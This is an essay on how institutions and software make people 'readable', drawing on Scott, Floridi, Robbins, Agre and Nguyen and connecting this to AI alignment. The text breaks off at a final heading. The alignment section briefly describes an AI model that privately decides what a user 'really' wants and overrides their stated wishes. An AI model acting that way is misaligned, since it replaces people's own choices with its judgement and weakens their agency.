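# Making People Readable to AI Systems, and What Is Lost

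## What it means to make people readable to a machine

Many automated systems work reliably only when people present themselves in a form that software can process. A bank's database stores names in a fixed set of characters, and a job site records a working life as a list of dates and job titles. People whose names or lives do not fit usually have to change what they report, and sometimes what they do. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how far an institution can read, count and compare the people and things it governs. Information is machine-readable when software can record and process it without a person interpreting it. Demands that people make themselves readable are much older than AI, but they matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want and value and to keep them open to correction, because a system can respond only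 to the information it receives.

*Case Studies Accuracy*, from Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, describes a patient who complained that an Irish hospital group was misspelling his name. The group left out the síneadh fada, the accent that marks a long vowel in written Irish and can turn one word into another (Seán is a man's name, while sean means "old"). Its patient administration software could not store the accent because it treats such characters as commands. The patient relied on his right under European data protection law to have inaccurate data corrected. The hospitals answered that they identified patients by number, that their other systems could not handle the accent either, and that their planned replacement software would not store it. The Commission sided with the hospitals. It reasoned that the purpose of the record was to treat the man, that the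 record did so without the accent, and that a name only some systems could store might have put his care at risk. It asked the hospitals to add a note to his file saying that the fada is part of his name.

*EBCDIC is incompatible with GDPR* (Eden, 2021) describes a similar dispute in which the Brussels Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. The court ruled for a customer whose bank had refused to put the accents in their name. The bank's customer database dated from 1995 and ran on a mainframe whose character code, with roots in punch cards, IBM had developed in 1963 and 1964. Both institutions pleaded the limits of their software, but the Irish regulator left the patient to live with those limits, while the Belgian court held the bank responsible for them. The risks of changing the software may partly explain the difference, since a mismatched laboratory result for a patient is worse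 than an expensive software project for a bank.

Accents are only one of the reasons software mishandles names. *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names* (McKenzie, 2010) lists wrong assumptions commonly built into software, such as that people have exactly one full name, that it fits in a certain space, that it never changes, and that everyone has a family name. McKenzie, a programmer living in Japan, went by six versions of his own full name, and many systems accepted none of them. He doubted that any system handled names properly. Massachusetts birth certificates still accept only the letters on a standard English keyboard, as Sullivan (2026) reported in *Massachusetts Birth Certificates Only Accept Standard English Keyboard Letters*, so a José born there is recorded as Jose.

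The harm in these cases is small, and some people would not notice it. But when the same mismatch involves a work history with gaps or a household that fits no benefits category, a job or an income is at stake. Somebody has to decide whether the system or the person will change. When the person has to change, what is gained and what is lost?

### Scientific forestry

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is the best-known study of institutions that changed the world to suit their records. Its first example is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted to know how much revenue their forests would yield and so needed to know how much saleable timber stood in them. They did not count the foliage that villagers fed to animals, the fruit, the kindling, the resin, the bark for medicines and tanning, or the grazing and hunting. They also left out most of the plants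 and nearly all the animals.

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, an early forest scientist, counted trees by sending assistants through a plot side by side, each carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They drove the matching nail into every tree they passed. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftovers gave the number of trees in each size class. Mathematicians then calculated how much wood a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, would yield at a given size. In modern notation, if a plot holds *n*ₖ trees of size *k* and a standard tree of that size yields *v*ₖ cubic metres, the forester's estimate for the plot is the sum of *n*ₖ × *v*ₖ over all sizes.

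The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely real trees resemble standard ones, and in an old mixed forest the resemblance was poor. Finer measurement or more uniform trees would have reduced the error, and over time the foresters grew more uniform trees. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees the same age. The new forest was easy to count and fell, and a supervisor could run it with crews who knew little about woodland.

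Pure spruce forests did very well at first. Spruce grows fast and sells well, and by the end of the nineteenth century German forestry had become the model for other countries. But a stand of spruce takes around eighty years to mature, so the foresters who planted the first crop never saw the second, which was often much worse. Scott cites the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce.

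Scott's explanation is that the first crop of spruce drew on soil that the old forest had built up over centuries from leaf litter, dead wood and mixed growth, and did not renew it. Clearing the undergrowth and fallen trunks had also removed the insects, birds and mammals that helped keep the soil fertile and control pests. Because neighbouring spruces were the same age and species, a pest or storm that could destroy one could destroy the others. Foresters later tried to replace some of what they had removed by hanging nesting boxes for birds and rearing ant colonies.

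Scott offered this forest as a parable, and it proves nothing about people. It is useful because the damage took so long to appear in the measurements. For most of a century, timber, the one quantity officials measured, looked healthy while the unmeasured things it depended on deteriorated, so anyone judging the scheme by its own figures in 1850 would have called it a success.

### Surnames

Permanent surnames are Scott's clearest example of an institution changing people so that it could read them. Unlike replanting a forest, introducing surnames required the people who would carry them to cooperate, or at least submit.

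One of Scott's examples is a Welshman who gave his name in court as John ap Thomas ap William, where "ap" means "son of". His neighbours could tell from this which John he was, and whose son and grandson, but it was nearly useless to an official who had never met Thomas or William. The court told John to take a fixed surname, and he took one from the place where he lived. Scott later argued in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online journal Cato Unbound, that local names are often more precise than official ones for someone who already knows the place. Official names help a stranger who must identify people in many places by the same method.

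The Spanish took the idea much further in the Philippines. In 1849 the governor, Narciso Clavería, issued a catalogue of surnames because he found that too few Filipinos had the kind his tax and census officials needed. Officials gave each town some pages of the alphabetical list to share out, so in some places nearly everyone ended up with a surname starting with the same letter. Teachers had orders to stop pupils from using any other name.

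Clavería's officials gave people the surnames they then recorded. The surnames were useful to more than the government. A person with a stable name can prove an inheritance or claim a pension, and Scott accepted that vaccination campaigns and disaster relief depend on the state being able to find its citizens. Descendants of those Filipinos also regard the assigned surnames as their own. But people can come to identify with a category that an institution forced on their grandparents, so their contentment with it now is weak evidence that the original demand was fair.

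### When legibility leads to disaster

Scott thought that surnames and timber tables lead to catastrophe only when combined with other conditions. In projects that ended very badly, such as Soviet collective farming and the forced resettlement of rural Tanzanians in the 1970s, he found four conditions together. The state had imposed an administrative ordering on nature and society, which gave it the means to act on whole populations. Its planners held what Scott called high-modernist beliefs, an overconfidence that science could redesign social life from above. The state was willing and able to use coercion to carry out the design, and civil society was too weak to resist.

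The Tanzanian government moved several million people into planned villages. Officials often put the villages along roads for easy access, with little regard for soil or water. Farmers who had known their old fields well ended up on land they knew nothing about.

The Irish hospitals meet only the first of the four conditions. Their patient could go to a privacy regulator, which consulted the country's language commissioner, and the patient got at least a note on his file. So we can't generalize from Tanzania to every rigid form. But people are not free just because they are unrecorded. The economist J. Bradford DeLong replied to Scott in Cato Unbound that tenants whom the emperor Justinian could not see were still at the mercy of landlords whose men beat them.

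The Tanzanian planners overrode what Scott called metis, a Greek word he used for practical knowledge that people gain by experience in one place and that is hard to write down as rules. His best-known example is the advice that Native Americans are said to have given settlers in New England, to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. A calendar date in an almanac is easier to print and check, but it is too early when spring comes late. Oak leaves also grow later in those years, so they remain a good guide to planting. Formal systems depend on metis more than their designers tend to admit. Scott pointed to the work-to-rule strike, in which workers bring a plant close to a standstill by following the written rules and doing nothing else.

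### Observing, inferring and requiring

An institution can make people readable by observing them, inferring things about them, or requiring them to change. Arguments about surveillance and automation often conflate these. The foresters did all three. They used the nails to observe existing trees and the standard tree to infer a volume of wood they had not measured. Then they changed the forest by replanting it.

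An institution that observes people records them as they are, as when a traffic engineer counts where pedestrians actually cross. The usual objection is about privacy, and it can be serious, but being counted doesn't stop pedestrians from crossing where they like.

Inference uses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know, and its characteristic failure is a mistake about the person. *The Other Sean Byrne Doesn't Exist* (Byrne, 2026) describes one such mistake. Apple refused Byrne access to App Store Connect, the service through which developers publish apps, because his details "fully" matched an entry on a US government list of restricted parties. The entry dates from 2009, grew out of the prosecution of an Irish aircraft-parts business, and appears to describe an employee who never existed. Apple already had Byrne's passport. He sent his full legal name and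 driver's licence and pointed out that he had never lived at the listed address, but had received no reply by mid-August. Being highly machine-readable did not help him, because the matching depended on his name. Such cases call for better evidence and someone with the authority to weigh it.

Requiring people to act differently, by contrast, may produce a record with no mistakes. Once John has a surname, the register that lists it is accurate. The political theorist Jacob Levy wrote in a letter to Cato Unbound (2010) that Scott's planners reshape the social world, and sometimes break it, to make it more knowable. He added that they often succeed, at least in learning what they need for their administrative purposes. Work can be changed in the same way, through what the computer scientist Philip Agre called capture, the reorganising of an activity so that a computer can record it as it happens.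 A right to correct errors, like the one the Irish patient invoked, is of little use here, because whatever is lost is missing from the activity itself and can't be found by checking the record against it.

In practice, people end up having to supply whatever a system uses to make inferences about them. A job applicant who learns that software screens for certain phrases will include them, and soon every applicant has to, even though no employer told them to.

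### Alignment and the values at stake

OpenAI gave a current statement of what alignment is for when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models taking more consequential actions must understand human intentions and values, so that they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The Spec now rests on five values: human agency, care, honesty and transparency, minimizing harm, and faithfulness to what people intend. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI presents the Spec as a target and says its models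 do not yet fully reflect it.

Machine-readability strains three of the things that alignment should protect. One is fidelity to what people want. If a system learns people's wishes only through fixed fields, it may follow the fields faithfully and still miss the wishes. A related failure occurs when a model guesses. OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

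People also need the power to refuse and to correct. Mowshowitz notes that, under the Spec, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and make their own actions legible. This makes the machine legible to the people who supervise it. In the cases of the hospital patient and Byrne, however, an institution was reading them, and they needed it to correct a record or a decision about them. A model could comply fully with the Spec inside an organisation that gives the people it processes no way to object.

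Making people readable to a machine can also limit their freedom to change what they value. The Spec's example is a user about to send an angry email who might regret it on reflection. The model may mention the possible regret, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user will decide as the user's decision. A record of past choices can limit people in the same way if a system keeps acting on it after they have changed.

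These values also show why a good fit between a system and its users is poor evidence of alignment. The fit improves when the system learns more about people, but it improves just as much when people start asking only for what the system can handle. The foresters' estimates improved in the same way once the trees were all spruce.

There are four competing views on whether people should make themselves readable to machines. The first is that they should adapt, because modest changes in behaviour let machines provide safety and service they otherwise could not. The second is that people lose by adapting, because whatever the machine cannot record tends to disappear from the activity and eventually from the person. The third is that it depends on the terms, since the same demand can be fair if people may refuse it, contest the result or be served another way, and oppressive if they may not.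 The fourth is that better machines make adapting unnecessary, because software that can handle ordinary speech and untidy lives no longer depends on fixed forms.

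## The case for asking people to adapt to the machine

A dishwasher sprays hot water around a closed box in which the plates stand in racks, and the box lets it work without the arms, eyes and judgement that a person would use. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses this example in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019) to explain enveloping, his term for shaping an environment around a machine so that the machine succeeds in it. He took the word from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space within which it can work. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), he pointed out that car manufacturers also build artificial environments around their robots, rather than sending them out into the world to build cars.

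Enveloping usually requires people to adapt too. The owner of a dishwasher scrapes the plates, stacks them so the water can reach them and keeps wooden spoons out. Few owners mind, because the person who adapts also gets the clean plates.

Floridi explains why enveloping works by separating a task's complexity from its difficulty. Complexity is how much computation the task takes, in steps and memory. Difficulty is how much skill it takes, such as manual dexterity. Tying a shoelace is simple but difficult, while washing a large pile of dishes is complex but easy. Machines handle complexity much better than difficulty, so engineers often do best to redesign a task so that it needs more computation and less skill. In 2016, Nike did this with a shoe that tightens itself using a sensor, a motor and cables, so it didn't have to invent a robot that could tie laces. Floridi adds that more capable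 machines need less enveloping. An adaptation made for a crude machine may therefore be unnecessary for a later one.

The case for enveloping is moral as well as practical. Floridi argued in *Technology, AI and ethics*, an interview with Görlach, that someone who makes the same movement all day at work is not really being treated as a human being, and that it is better to give such work to a machine. A factory redesign that makes this possible contributes to human dignity. The displaced worker still needs an income, though, and Floridi (2022) wrote in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* that society should bear the costs of disrupted jobs and everyone should share the benefits.

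### Narrow inputs

Suppose a website lets people type their date of birth in any format, and someone enters 03/04/1985. A British user means 3 April and an American means March 4, but the software has no way to distinguish them. The same problem affects every date whose day is 12 or lower, except those where the day and the month are the same number. There are 12 × 12 − 12 = 132 such dates, more than a third of the year. A menu with the names of the months removes the ambiguity and adds a second or two for each user.

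Narrow inputs also make software easier to test. A benefits form with five options for housing, six for employment and four for marital status allows 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 combinations, and a tester can try every one before the form goes into use. If applicants instead describe their circumstances in a box that holds 20 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, there are 27²⁰ possible entries, or about 4 × 10²⁸. A tester can try only a tiny sample of these and may miss the entry that breaks the system.

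Voice assistants show what can go wrong when almost anything counts as an input. In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019), a philosopher of technology, describes a woman whose Amazon Echo recorded a private conversation with her husband and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said the device had mistaken parts of the conversation for a series of commands. Other owners could learn little from this about how to prevent it, because they did not know which combinations of sounds would set the device off. With a send button, they would have known which action sends a message.

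But a fixed field only prevents the software from misreading an answer. A refugee who does not know her date of birth still has to pick one, and the software will accept it as valid. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit, and the software misreads 50 of them when they can type freely. A menu eliminates those errors, but 20 people find no option that fits and choose a wrong one. The menu produces fewer errors overall, but they fall on people in the same few unusual situations, who will have the same problem with every form that copies the list. The tester who tried all 120 combinations will not have noticed, because each wrong answer is a permitted one. An "other" option with room to explain would help most of these people, if somebody reads the explanations.

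### Shared standards

People need to predict each other, and they had standards for this long before computers. A driver can cross a junction at a green light without slowing to study the cars on the side road, because she expects them to stop at red and doesn't need to know anything else about their drivers.

Aviation has gone further and standardised speech. In March 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, after one of them began its take-off without clearance. Its co-pilot had radioed something like "we are now at take-off", and the controller, who thought the plane was waiting in position, began his answer with "OK". International rules now reserve the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling a take-off clearance, and pilots and controllers say "departure" at other times. Pilots also repeat clearances back so that the controller can catch mistakes.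 They give up very little, since hardly anyone cares about phrasing a clearance their own way.

Some standards make it easier to behave fairly as well as safely. In an interview with Chojnowski, Floridi gives the example of the English habit of queuing at bus stops. He thinks a queue makes good behaviour easier, though he sees nothing ethical in the queue itself. He calls such arrangements "infraethics", by analogy with infrastructure. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has extended the argument to pedestrians, and would ask them to behave predictably around driverless cars.

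The success of traffic lights is good evidence for standards that rule out a few dangerous actions, but weaker evidence for standards that list everything a person may say. Floridi distinguishes the rules of chess, which define every move a player can make, from the rules of football, which forbid some actions and leave the rest to the players. Massimo Durante argues, in the debate on Floridi's work that opens with Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, that chess-like rules make behaviour easier to predict and compute. Traffic law is closer to football, because it requires drivers to stop at red but lets them go where they like, for any reason. Pilots, too, may use plain language when no standard phrase fits. A form that accepts only listed answers is closer to chess, because an applicant whose situation is not on the list has no accurate answer to choose.

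### Equal treatment

An official with wide discretion can use it to favor a cousin, or an applicant who pays a bribe or went to the right school. Fixed criteria make this harder. If a benefit goes to every household with two or more children and an income below a published limit, a family that is refused can check whether it qualified, and an auditor can look for recipients who didn't. Such a rule works only if the office has the same facts about every applicant. This is a serious reason to ask people to submit their circumstances in a standard form, since accounts told in different ways are hard to compare.

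However, this argument supports explicit rules, which many AI systems do not use. Robbins thinks it is unacceptable to refuse people a loan without explanation, and notes that machine-learning systems often cannot explain their decisions. An applicant who fills in every field of a standard form and then receives an unexplained score has taken on the burden of the form without the protection that justified it.

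Fixed criteria also move discretion from the clerk to whoever writes the criteria. A rule that requires ten years at one address applies equally to everyone and still shuts out people who move for seasonal work. But the rule is at least public, so the people it excludes can find it and argue against it, which is much harder with a clerk's private preferences.

### Being counted

Institutions often give nothing to people they have no record of. A child without a birth certificate may be unable to prove that she is old enough to start school or too young to marry. A town that the census undercounts may get fewer clinics and teachers than it needs.

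The US Census Bureau estimates how many people its census missed by conducting a separate Post-Enumeration Survey and matching the two sets of records person by person. Suppose the census counts 900 people in a district. The survey independently finds 100 people there, and 90 of them also appear in the census. The census has apparently caught 90 percent of the residents, so the true population is about 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000. Using this method, with corrections for duplicates and other errors, the Bureau found that the 2020 census had undercounted Black people by 3.30 percent, Hispanic people by 4.99 percent, and American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations by 5.64 percent. It had overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.64 percent. The national total was nearly right, but because census figures help determine each state's seats in Congress and the distribution of federal money,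 these errors can shift representation and funding from some communities to others.

These figures show who was missing but don't measure how much each community lost as a result. They also give little support for stricter demands on individuals. The Bureau found the gap through its own extra work, and asking residents for more documents would probably have widened it.

People missing from the data can also get worse service from AI. Robbins cites skin-cancer detectors that were trained mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients and perform poorly on darker skin. Patients with dark skin would benefit if the training data included more pictures of skin like theirs. Again, most of the work falls to the institution, which has to collect the pictures.

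Another contributor to the Syndicate debate, Alessandro Blasimme, observes that many digital tools and objects do not exist for us unless we can appear to them as data. This gives each person a good reason to register, but it is a poor defence of the service that requires registration, because a school that turns away children without certificates has itself made the certificates necessary. The case for being counted is strongest when counting places little burden on people and those who aren't counted can still get services. It is much weaker when people need a record to get food, as in India, where some must pass a biometric check to collect subsidised food.

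### Floridi's own warning

Floridi never argued that people should adapt to machines without limit. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) warned that technologies might shape our surroundings and "constrain us to adjust to them" because they would not work otherwise. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi (2013) called enveloping a great opportunity, but asked whether it would empower people or force them to adjust. He told Chojnowski more bluntly that people are malleable, fragile and lazy while the machines are rigid, so people are more likely to adapt when the two do not fit.

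In 2011 he advised rejecting the worst distortions and knowingly tolerating others, especially those that do not matter or that serve as stopgaps until a better design arrives. Imagining what a technology will demand of its users could also help designers lower those demands. By his standard, the menu of months is harmless. Stopgaps deserve more suspicion because they tend to last. The Belgian bank that refused to store a customer's accents was defending its use of a character code from the 1960s.

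Floridi also worries about consent. Replying to Durante, he wrote that citizens may come to live under rules that are built into digital systems and that they neither perceive nor have meaningfully agreed to. A job applicant, for example, may not know that software has discarded her application because of a gap in her dates, whereas a driver can see a traffic light and complain to the council about it.

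### Confining the machine instead

Floridi uses the metaphor of enveloping to describe the conditions under which machines succeed. Robbins borrows it, using "envelopment" to describe the conditions under which it is acceptable to use them. His envelope confines the machine so that it does not hurt people. To build one, he argues, society must know the machine's training data, possible inputs and outputs, function and boundaries, but need not know how it reaches its decisions. He imagines a machine with spinning blades and swinging hammers whose workings nobody understands, and argues that it would still be acceptable inside the protected arena of *Robot Wars*, a television show in which robots fight each other.

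Limiting what a machine can do reduces the need to limit what people do around it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, would be harmless even if its input were live camera footage from all over the world, because it can only make legal moves in a board game. Robbins's medical example is a program he calls Cortis, which listens to emergency calls and reports whether the caller's voice matches patterns associated with cardiac arrest. Callers do not have to speak in any special way. A false alarm may waste an ambulance trip. If the program misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins reasons, the patient is no worse off than on a call without it. That holds only as long as operators keep using their own judgement. An operator who has learned to relax when the program raises no alarm may miss a case she would once have caught, so the limits also have to cover how staff use the program.

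The two ideas assign costs differently. In 2019 Floridi thought an autonomous shuttle was plausible at an airport but not as his village's school bus, whose driver has to cope with snow, country roads and missing signals. Suppose a bus company wants to run driverless buses in many such villages. It could spend £10 million on a more capable bus. Or it could keep the cheaper bus and have the villages adapt, with parents walking their children to a few marked stops and residents keeping carts, dogs and bicycles off the road at certain hours. Suppose adapting would cost £15 million, counting people's time and trouble, with £3 million falling on the company and £12 million on the villagers. A company that considers only what makes its bus succeed will choose adaptation, because the villagers' costs don't appear in its accounts. It will save £7 million, but everyone together will be £5 million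 worse off.

Under Robbins's standard, the company would first have to say what envelope its bus needs, and the villages could then decide that it was not worth having. If they refused, the burden of the mismatch would return to the company, which is best placed to reduce it. The company would have to improve the bus, pay the villages enough to change their minds, or go without the business.

Robbins concedes that an envelope can itself be unethical. A road built entirely for driverless cars would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and people too poor to buy a new car might be left with crumbling roads as money went to the driverless ones. A fence around a machine also restricts people, so it matters how they used the space before. An enclosed shuttle route at an airport takes little from anyone, because the public already keeps off the service roads, but enclosing a village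 street would take it away from the people who use it.

His standard can also deprive people of useful machines. Robbins holds that it would be unethical to introduce a machine where a suitable envelope is too hard to build, and in 2019 he gave driverless cars as an example. They have since begun carrying passengers on ordinary city streets. Elon Musk had claimed that people who opposed autonomous cars were "killing people". Robbins replied that enveloped AI, such as fraud detection and X-ray analysis, leaves plenty of room for progress. This does not answer Musk, because a good X-ray reader does not help someone who dies in a crash that a better driver would have avoided. Ugo Pagallo argues more generally in the Syndicate debate that societies that underuse a technology out of fear or ignorance miss out on its benefits. In the bus example, if the village turned down a good bus, some of the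 loss would fall on its children.

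## The case that people lose what the machine cannot record

The bus example assumed that the villagers' time and trouble came to £12 million. A real company could estimate how long parents would spend walking to the marked stops. It would struggle to put a number on the loss to neighbours who used to stop and talk in the road at hours when they must now keep off it, and it would probably leave that loss out. Some critics of computing argue that such omissions come from the way people build information systems, so more careful accounting would not fix them.

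In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), the computer scientist Philip Agre contrasted two ways of thinking about privacy. The familiar one, surveillance, grew out of experience with secret police and uses visual metaphors such as "Big Brother is watching". The other, capture, grew out of the ordinary practice of applied computing and takes its metaphors from language. A system designer often needs people to do things differently, whereas a spy wants his target to carry on as usual.

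### How capture works

In *Changing Places*, Agre (2001) divides capture into five stages and illustrates them with a library. In the first stage, analysis, a systems analyst studies an activity and reduces it to a small set of elements. For a library, these might be patrons, books, and the actions of checking a book out, returning it and declaring it missing.

In the articulation stage, the analyst writes a grammar of action, the fixed set of steps and permitted orders into which the activity must fit. Agre uses "grammar" in the technical sense of a set of rules that generates every permitted sequence and no others. For example, a library system might record three actions, which are checking a book out (O), returning it (R) and declaring it missing (M). The book starts on the shelf, a librarian can declare it missing only while it is on loan, and doing so closes its record. Of the 3⁴ = 81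 possible four-step sequences, this grammar permits two, OROR and OROM.

Imposition makes people follow the grammar. The library installs a theft detector and posts a guard near the door so that nobody can leave with a book they haven't checked out. Instrumentation adds a way to record what people do, such as bar codes on the books and a scanner at the desk. This is usually straightforward, because people already act in the separate steps that the system needs. Instrumentation doesn't require a computer. For example, double-entry bookkeeping makes people write down each transaction in a form that an auditor can check later.

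The last stage is elaboration, in which people find further uses for the accumulated records. Agre says these uses include surveillance, marketing, advice and quality control, and may be good or bad. For example, a librarian could use loan records to decide whether to order more copies of a popular novel, and a police officer could ask to see who had borrowed a book on explosives.

A reader gives up very little at the library desk. Agre also wrote about people whose work borders on computing, and some of them, such as those who must encode their dealings with patients for a hospital's record system, have more to lose. A nurse might visit an elderly man at home twice a week to dress an ulcer on his leg. She chats with him while she unwraps the old bandage, and she can usually tell how much pain he is in from how he comes to the door.

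An analyst studying such visits might reduce them to a patient, a wound, a dressing and some medicines, and to actions such as confirming the patient's identity, scoring his pain from 0 to 10, measuring the wound and changing the dressing. The grammar might put identity first and the pain score second, and let the nurse close the visit only when every field has an entry. Her employer imposes this grammar by counting only closed visits. The instruments are a tablet that stamps each entry with the time and a camera to photograph the wound. Later, managers use the records to compare minutes per visit, researchers to compare dressings, and the finance office to send bills.

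Some of the gains are large. A nurse who covers the next visit can see whether the wound has grown, and a list of allergies can stop her from giving the man a harmful drug. But over the past month he has grown quieter and there has been less food in his kitchen, and the form has no field for either. The nurse also now asks about pain as soon as she arrives, before he has settled. He says it's nothing much, and she enters a 2. The entry accurately records what he said, but she would have learned more under the old routine.

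### The price of structure

Agre thought every designer of such systems faces a trade-off. The more structure a system imposes, the more functions it can provide, but people have to supply the structured information by filling in paperwork, swiping cards or sticking to a controlled vocabulary. They may balk at the effort, do their main work worse, or use the system superficially. His example is software that records the reasons for engineers' design decisions. If engineers must split their reasoning into very small units, they can search and simulate it better afterwards, but the design work slows down and the records may not be worth the delay.

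If the nurse's form has 30 fields and each takes 20 seconds, it adds 10 minutes to a visit. Over eight visits a day, that is 80 minutes, or a sixth of an eight-hour shift. The fields for identity, allergies and medicines probably provide most of the safety benefit. Fields added later may serve research or billing, but each still takes her 20 seconds. Forms tend to grow because the person who adds a field seldom has to fill it in, and the bus company prefers marked stops for the same reason.

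Agre saw three ways for a designer to respond and called them all unpalatable. He was writing about context-aware devices, which adjust to what the people around them are doing. One of his examples is a device that helps people run a meeting.

A designer can limit a device to recording physical facts, such as temperature and noise, and whatever people already do through computerised tools. This imposes nothing new on anyone, but the device may then detect six people in a warm room and not whether their meeting has begun. A meeting exists only because the participants treat what they are doing as a meeting, and they drift from small talk into business and return to items they had closed.

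Alternatively, the designer can impose a finer grammar. The chair might press a button to open each item, and nobody could go back to an earlier one. The device would then work, but the meeting would be more rigid. Agre also expected political struggles over surveillance and control.

The remaining choice is to use proxies and accept some mistakes. Agre describes a public display that showed passersby changing selections of information. A camera tracked their heads, and the system treated a glance at the screen as interest in the topic. Wrong guesses did little harm. But people soon wanted to control the display, and its designers noticed them wanting clearer cues about which movements did what. Once people know that the display responds to head movements, they can use those movements as commands, and the designers then need a grammar after all.

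Agre predicted that tools for meetings would "fail annoyingly" if they had to guess when one had started. He left open whether AI could infer such things, and current language models follow a conversation far better than any software from 2001. More accurate guesses make proxies more attractive, but people can still adapt their behavior to those proxies. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, a 2024 essay by security researcher Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan on the blog Schneier on Security, gives examples. Some restaurants have named themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to suit searches in mapping apps, and songwriters put the catchy chorus near the beginning to exploit Spotify's algorithms.

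These anecdotes do not show how common such behaviour is or how much it matters. The restaurant, for example, may cook exactly as it did before. But Schneier and Raghavan also worry about inference because, they argue, software now produces the simplifications that Scott's officials once made by hand, and does so far faster and more widely. AI tools turn raw data into an approximate picture that other software can act on, though the person nominally in charge may not understand it. With a form, by contrast, an applicant can at least see that no option fits her.

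A machine that requires people to change their behaviour less may need to observe more of it. Gekker and Hind (2019), in *Infrastructural Surveillance*, describe claims that connected and autonomous vehicles need total surveillance of their passengers and surroundings to operate. Pedestrians who don't have to change how they walk may have to accept that passing cars film them.

### Data that has to travel

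Besides changing an activity through capture, a recording system leaves much of it out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why this happens even when everyone involved means well. In *The Limits of Data*, a 2024 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls meeting researchers who were building AI to make "good art" and had measured it by the hours people spent watching Netflix. When he objected that this might measure addictiveness, they offered to use a better large dataset if he could show them one. He thinks it very unlikely that one will ever exist.

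Nguyen argues that data must make sense to strangers. He gives every student essay both a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. In the comments, he may focus on the writing if the student wants to be a journalist, or on how an ethical theory applies to real cases if the student is in nursing. He can also refer to their hours of discussion. A law school's admissions office has no access to that history and no time to read thousands of comments, but it can average letter grades in moments. Strangers can use the grade because it leaves out everything that depends on knowing the student.

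Land measurement changed in a similar way. A "hide" was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so anyone assessing one had to know the soil, the fish in the rivers, the deer in the woods and what happened in a drought. A distant official could not check this form of metis, and centralised bureaucracies tended to replace hides with acres, which anyone can measure, though two 100-acre farms may feed very different numbers of people.

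Adding a comment box does not solve the problem. Nguyen's university gives him one when he enters grades, but nobody can aggregate what he writes there, and little of it reaches senior decision-makers. The nurse could type that her patient's kitchen was nearly empty, but the remark might stay in his record all winter without anyone acting on it.

Categories also leave things out, and Nguyen argues that the choice of categories always serves somebody's interests. He takes an example from the scholars Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. The International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to compile statistics on causes of death, has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. It has only two entries for falls in the natural world, one for cliffs and one for everything else, including trees and haystacks. If many farm workers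 in a district die falling out of trees, an official who reads only the coded totals will not know.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that Nguyen's trade-off applies only to data aggregated from many people in many contexts, and that someone who looks at data about one person in one context gets the nuance back. The photographs of the ulcer support him, because a dated series will show the nurse more than she could remember. But Nguyen is mainly concerned with institutions that make policy for thousands of people, and they rely on aggregated data.

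*The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a largely sympathetic reply in the same journal, adds that some social categorisation is necessary. Nguyen would agree, since he calls public metrics a powerful tool against bias and corruption and warns that trusting local experts can let corruption in. Schneier and Raghavan think the modern era of systems improved on what came before, because it is better to have laws than rulers. All of them object to people deciding from the record alone, but none wants to abolish records. An admissions officer who reads a few essays alongside the grades already meets part of their objection.

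### When the measure becomes the goal

Nguyen's second argument is that people who live with a metric for a long time can come to want the measure itself. He calls this value capture, in which a simplified, usually numerical version of a person's values replaces the richer original. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to get healthier, then skips a swim because swimming adds no steps. Nguyen's own examples include academics who aim for citations instead of understanding, and journalists who aim for clicks instead of newsworthiness.

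In exchange, people can see clearly from a score how they are doing, which they never can with a goal like "understanding" or "health". In his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why the scoring systems that make games so enjoyable can take the meaning out of work and education. They differ partly because a player takes on a board game's goal for an evening and drops it when the game ends, while an employee cannot drop a performance metric so easily. The metric also usually measures all her colleagues in the same way, whatever they came to the job to do.

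A nurse who rushes through the form to satisfy her manager, and then sits down to talk with her patient, is gaming the metric, but she still knows what a good visit is. Value capture happens if she comes to believe that a good visit is one with every field complete. She then sees nothing to complain about, and Nguyen thinks people in her position will not notice what they are overlooking.

This makes the theory hard to test, because a critic can read contentment as a symptom. One check is to remove the metric. If the nurse goes back to long conversations once nobody counts closed visits, she was responding to an incentive and her values had survived. Some changes in values are improvements. A person who starts walking for the step count may discover she loves walking, and it would be odd to say the tracker damaged her.

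Metrics can shape an AI system without anyone adopting them as personal values. Nguyen cites the AI ethicists Sina Fazelpour and David Danks on algorithms that predict student success. Administrators chose the targets, so "success" usually meant graduating and not dropping out, and left out mental health and a rich social life. A student could object to that definition if she knew about it. Value capture is a harder problem for alignment because people themselves ask for the simplified version of their values, and a system may give them exactly that. An assistant that helps a journalist get more clicks does what she asked but may not serve the aims that led her into journalism.

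### Clicking "I agree"

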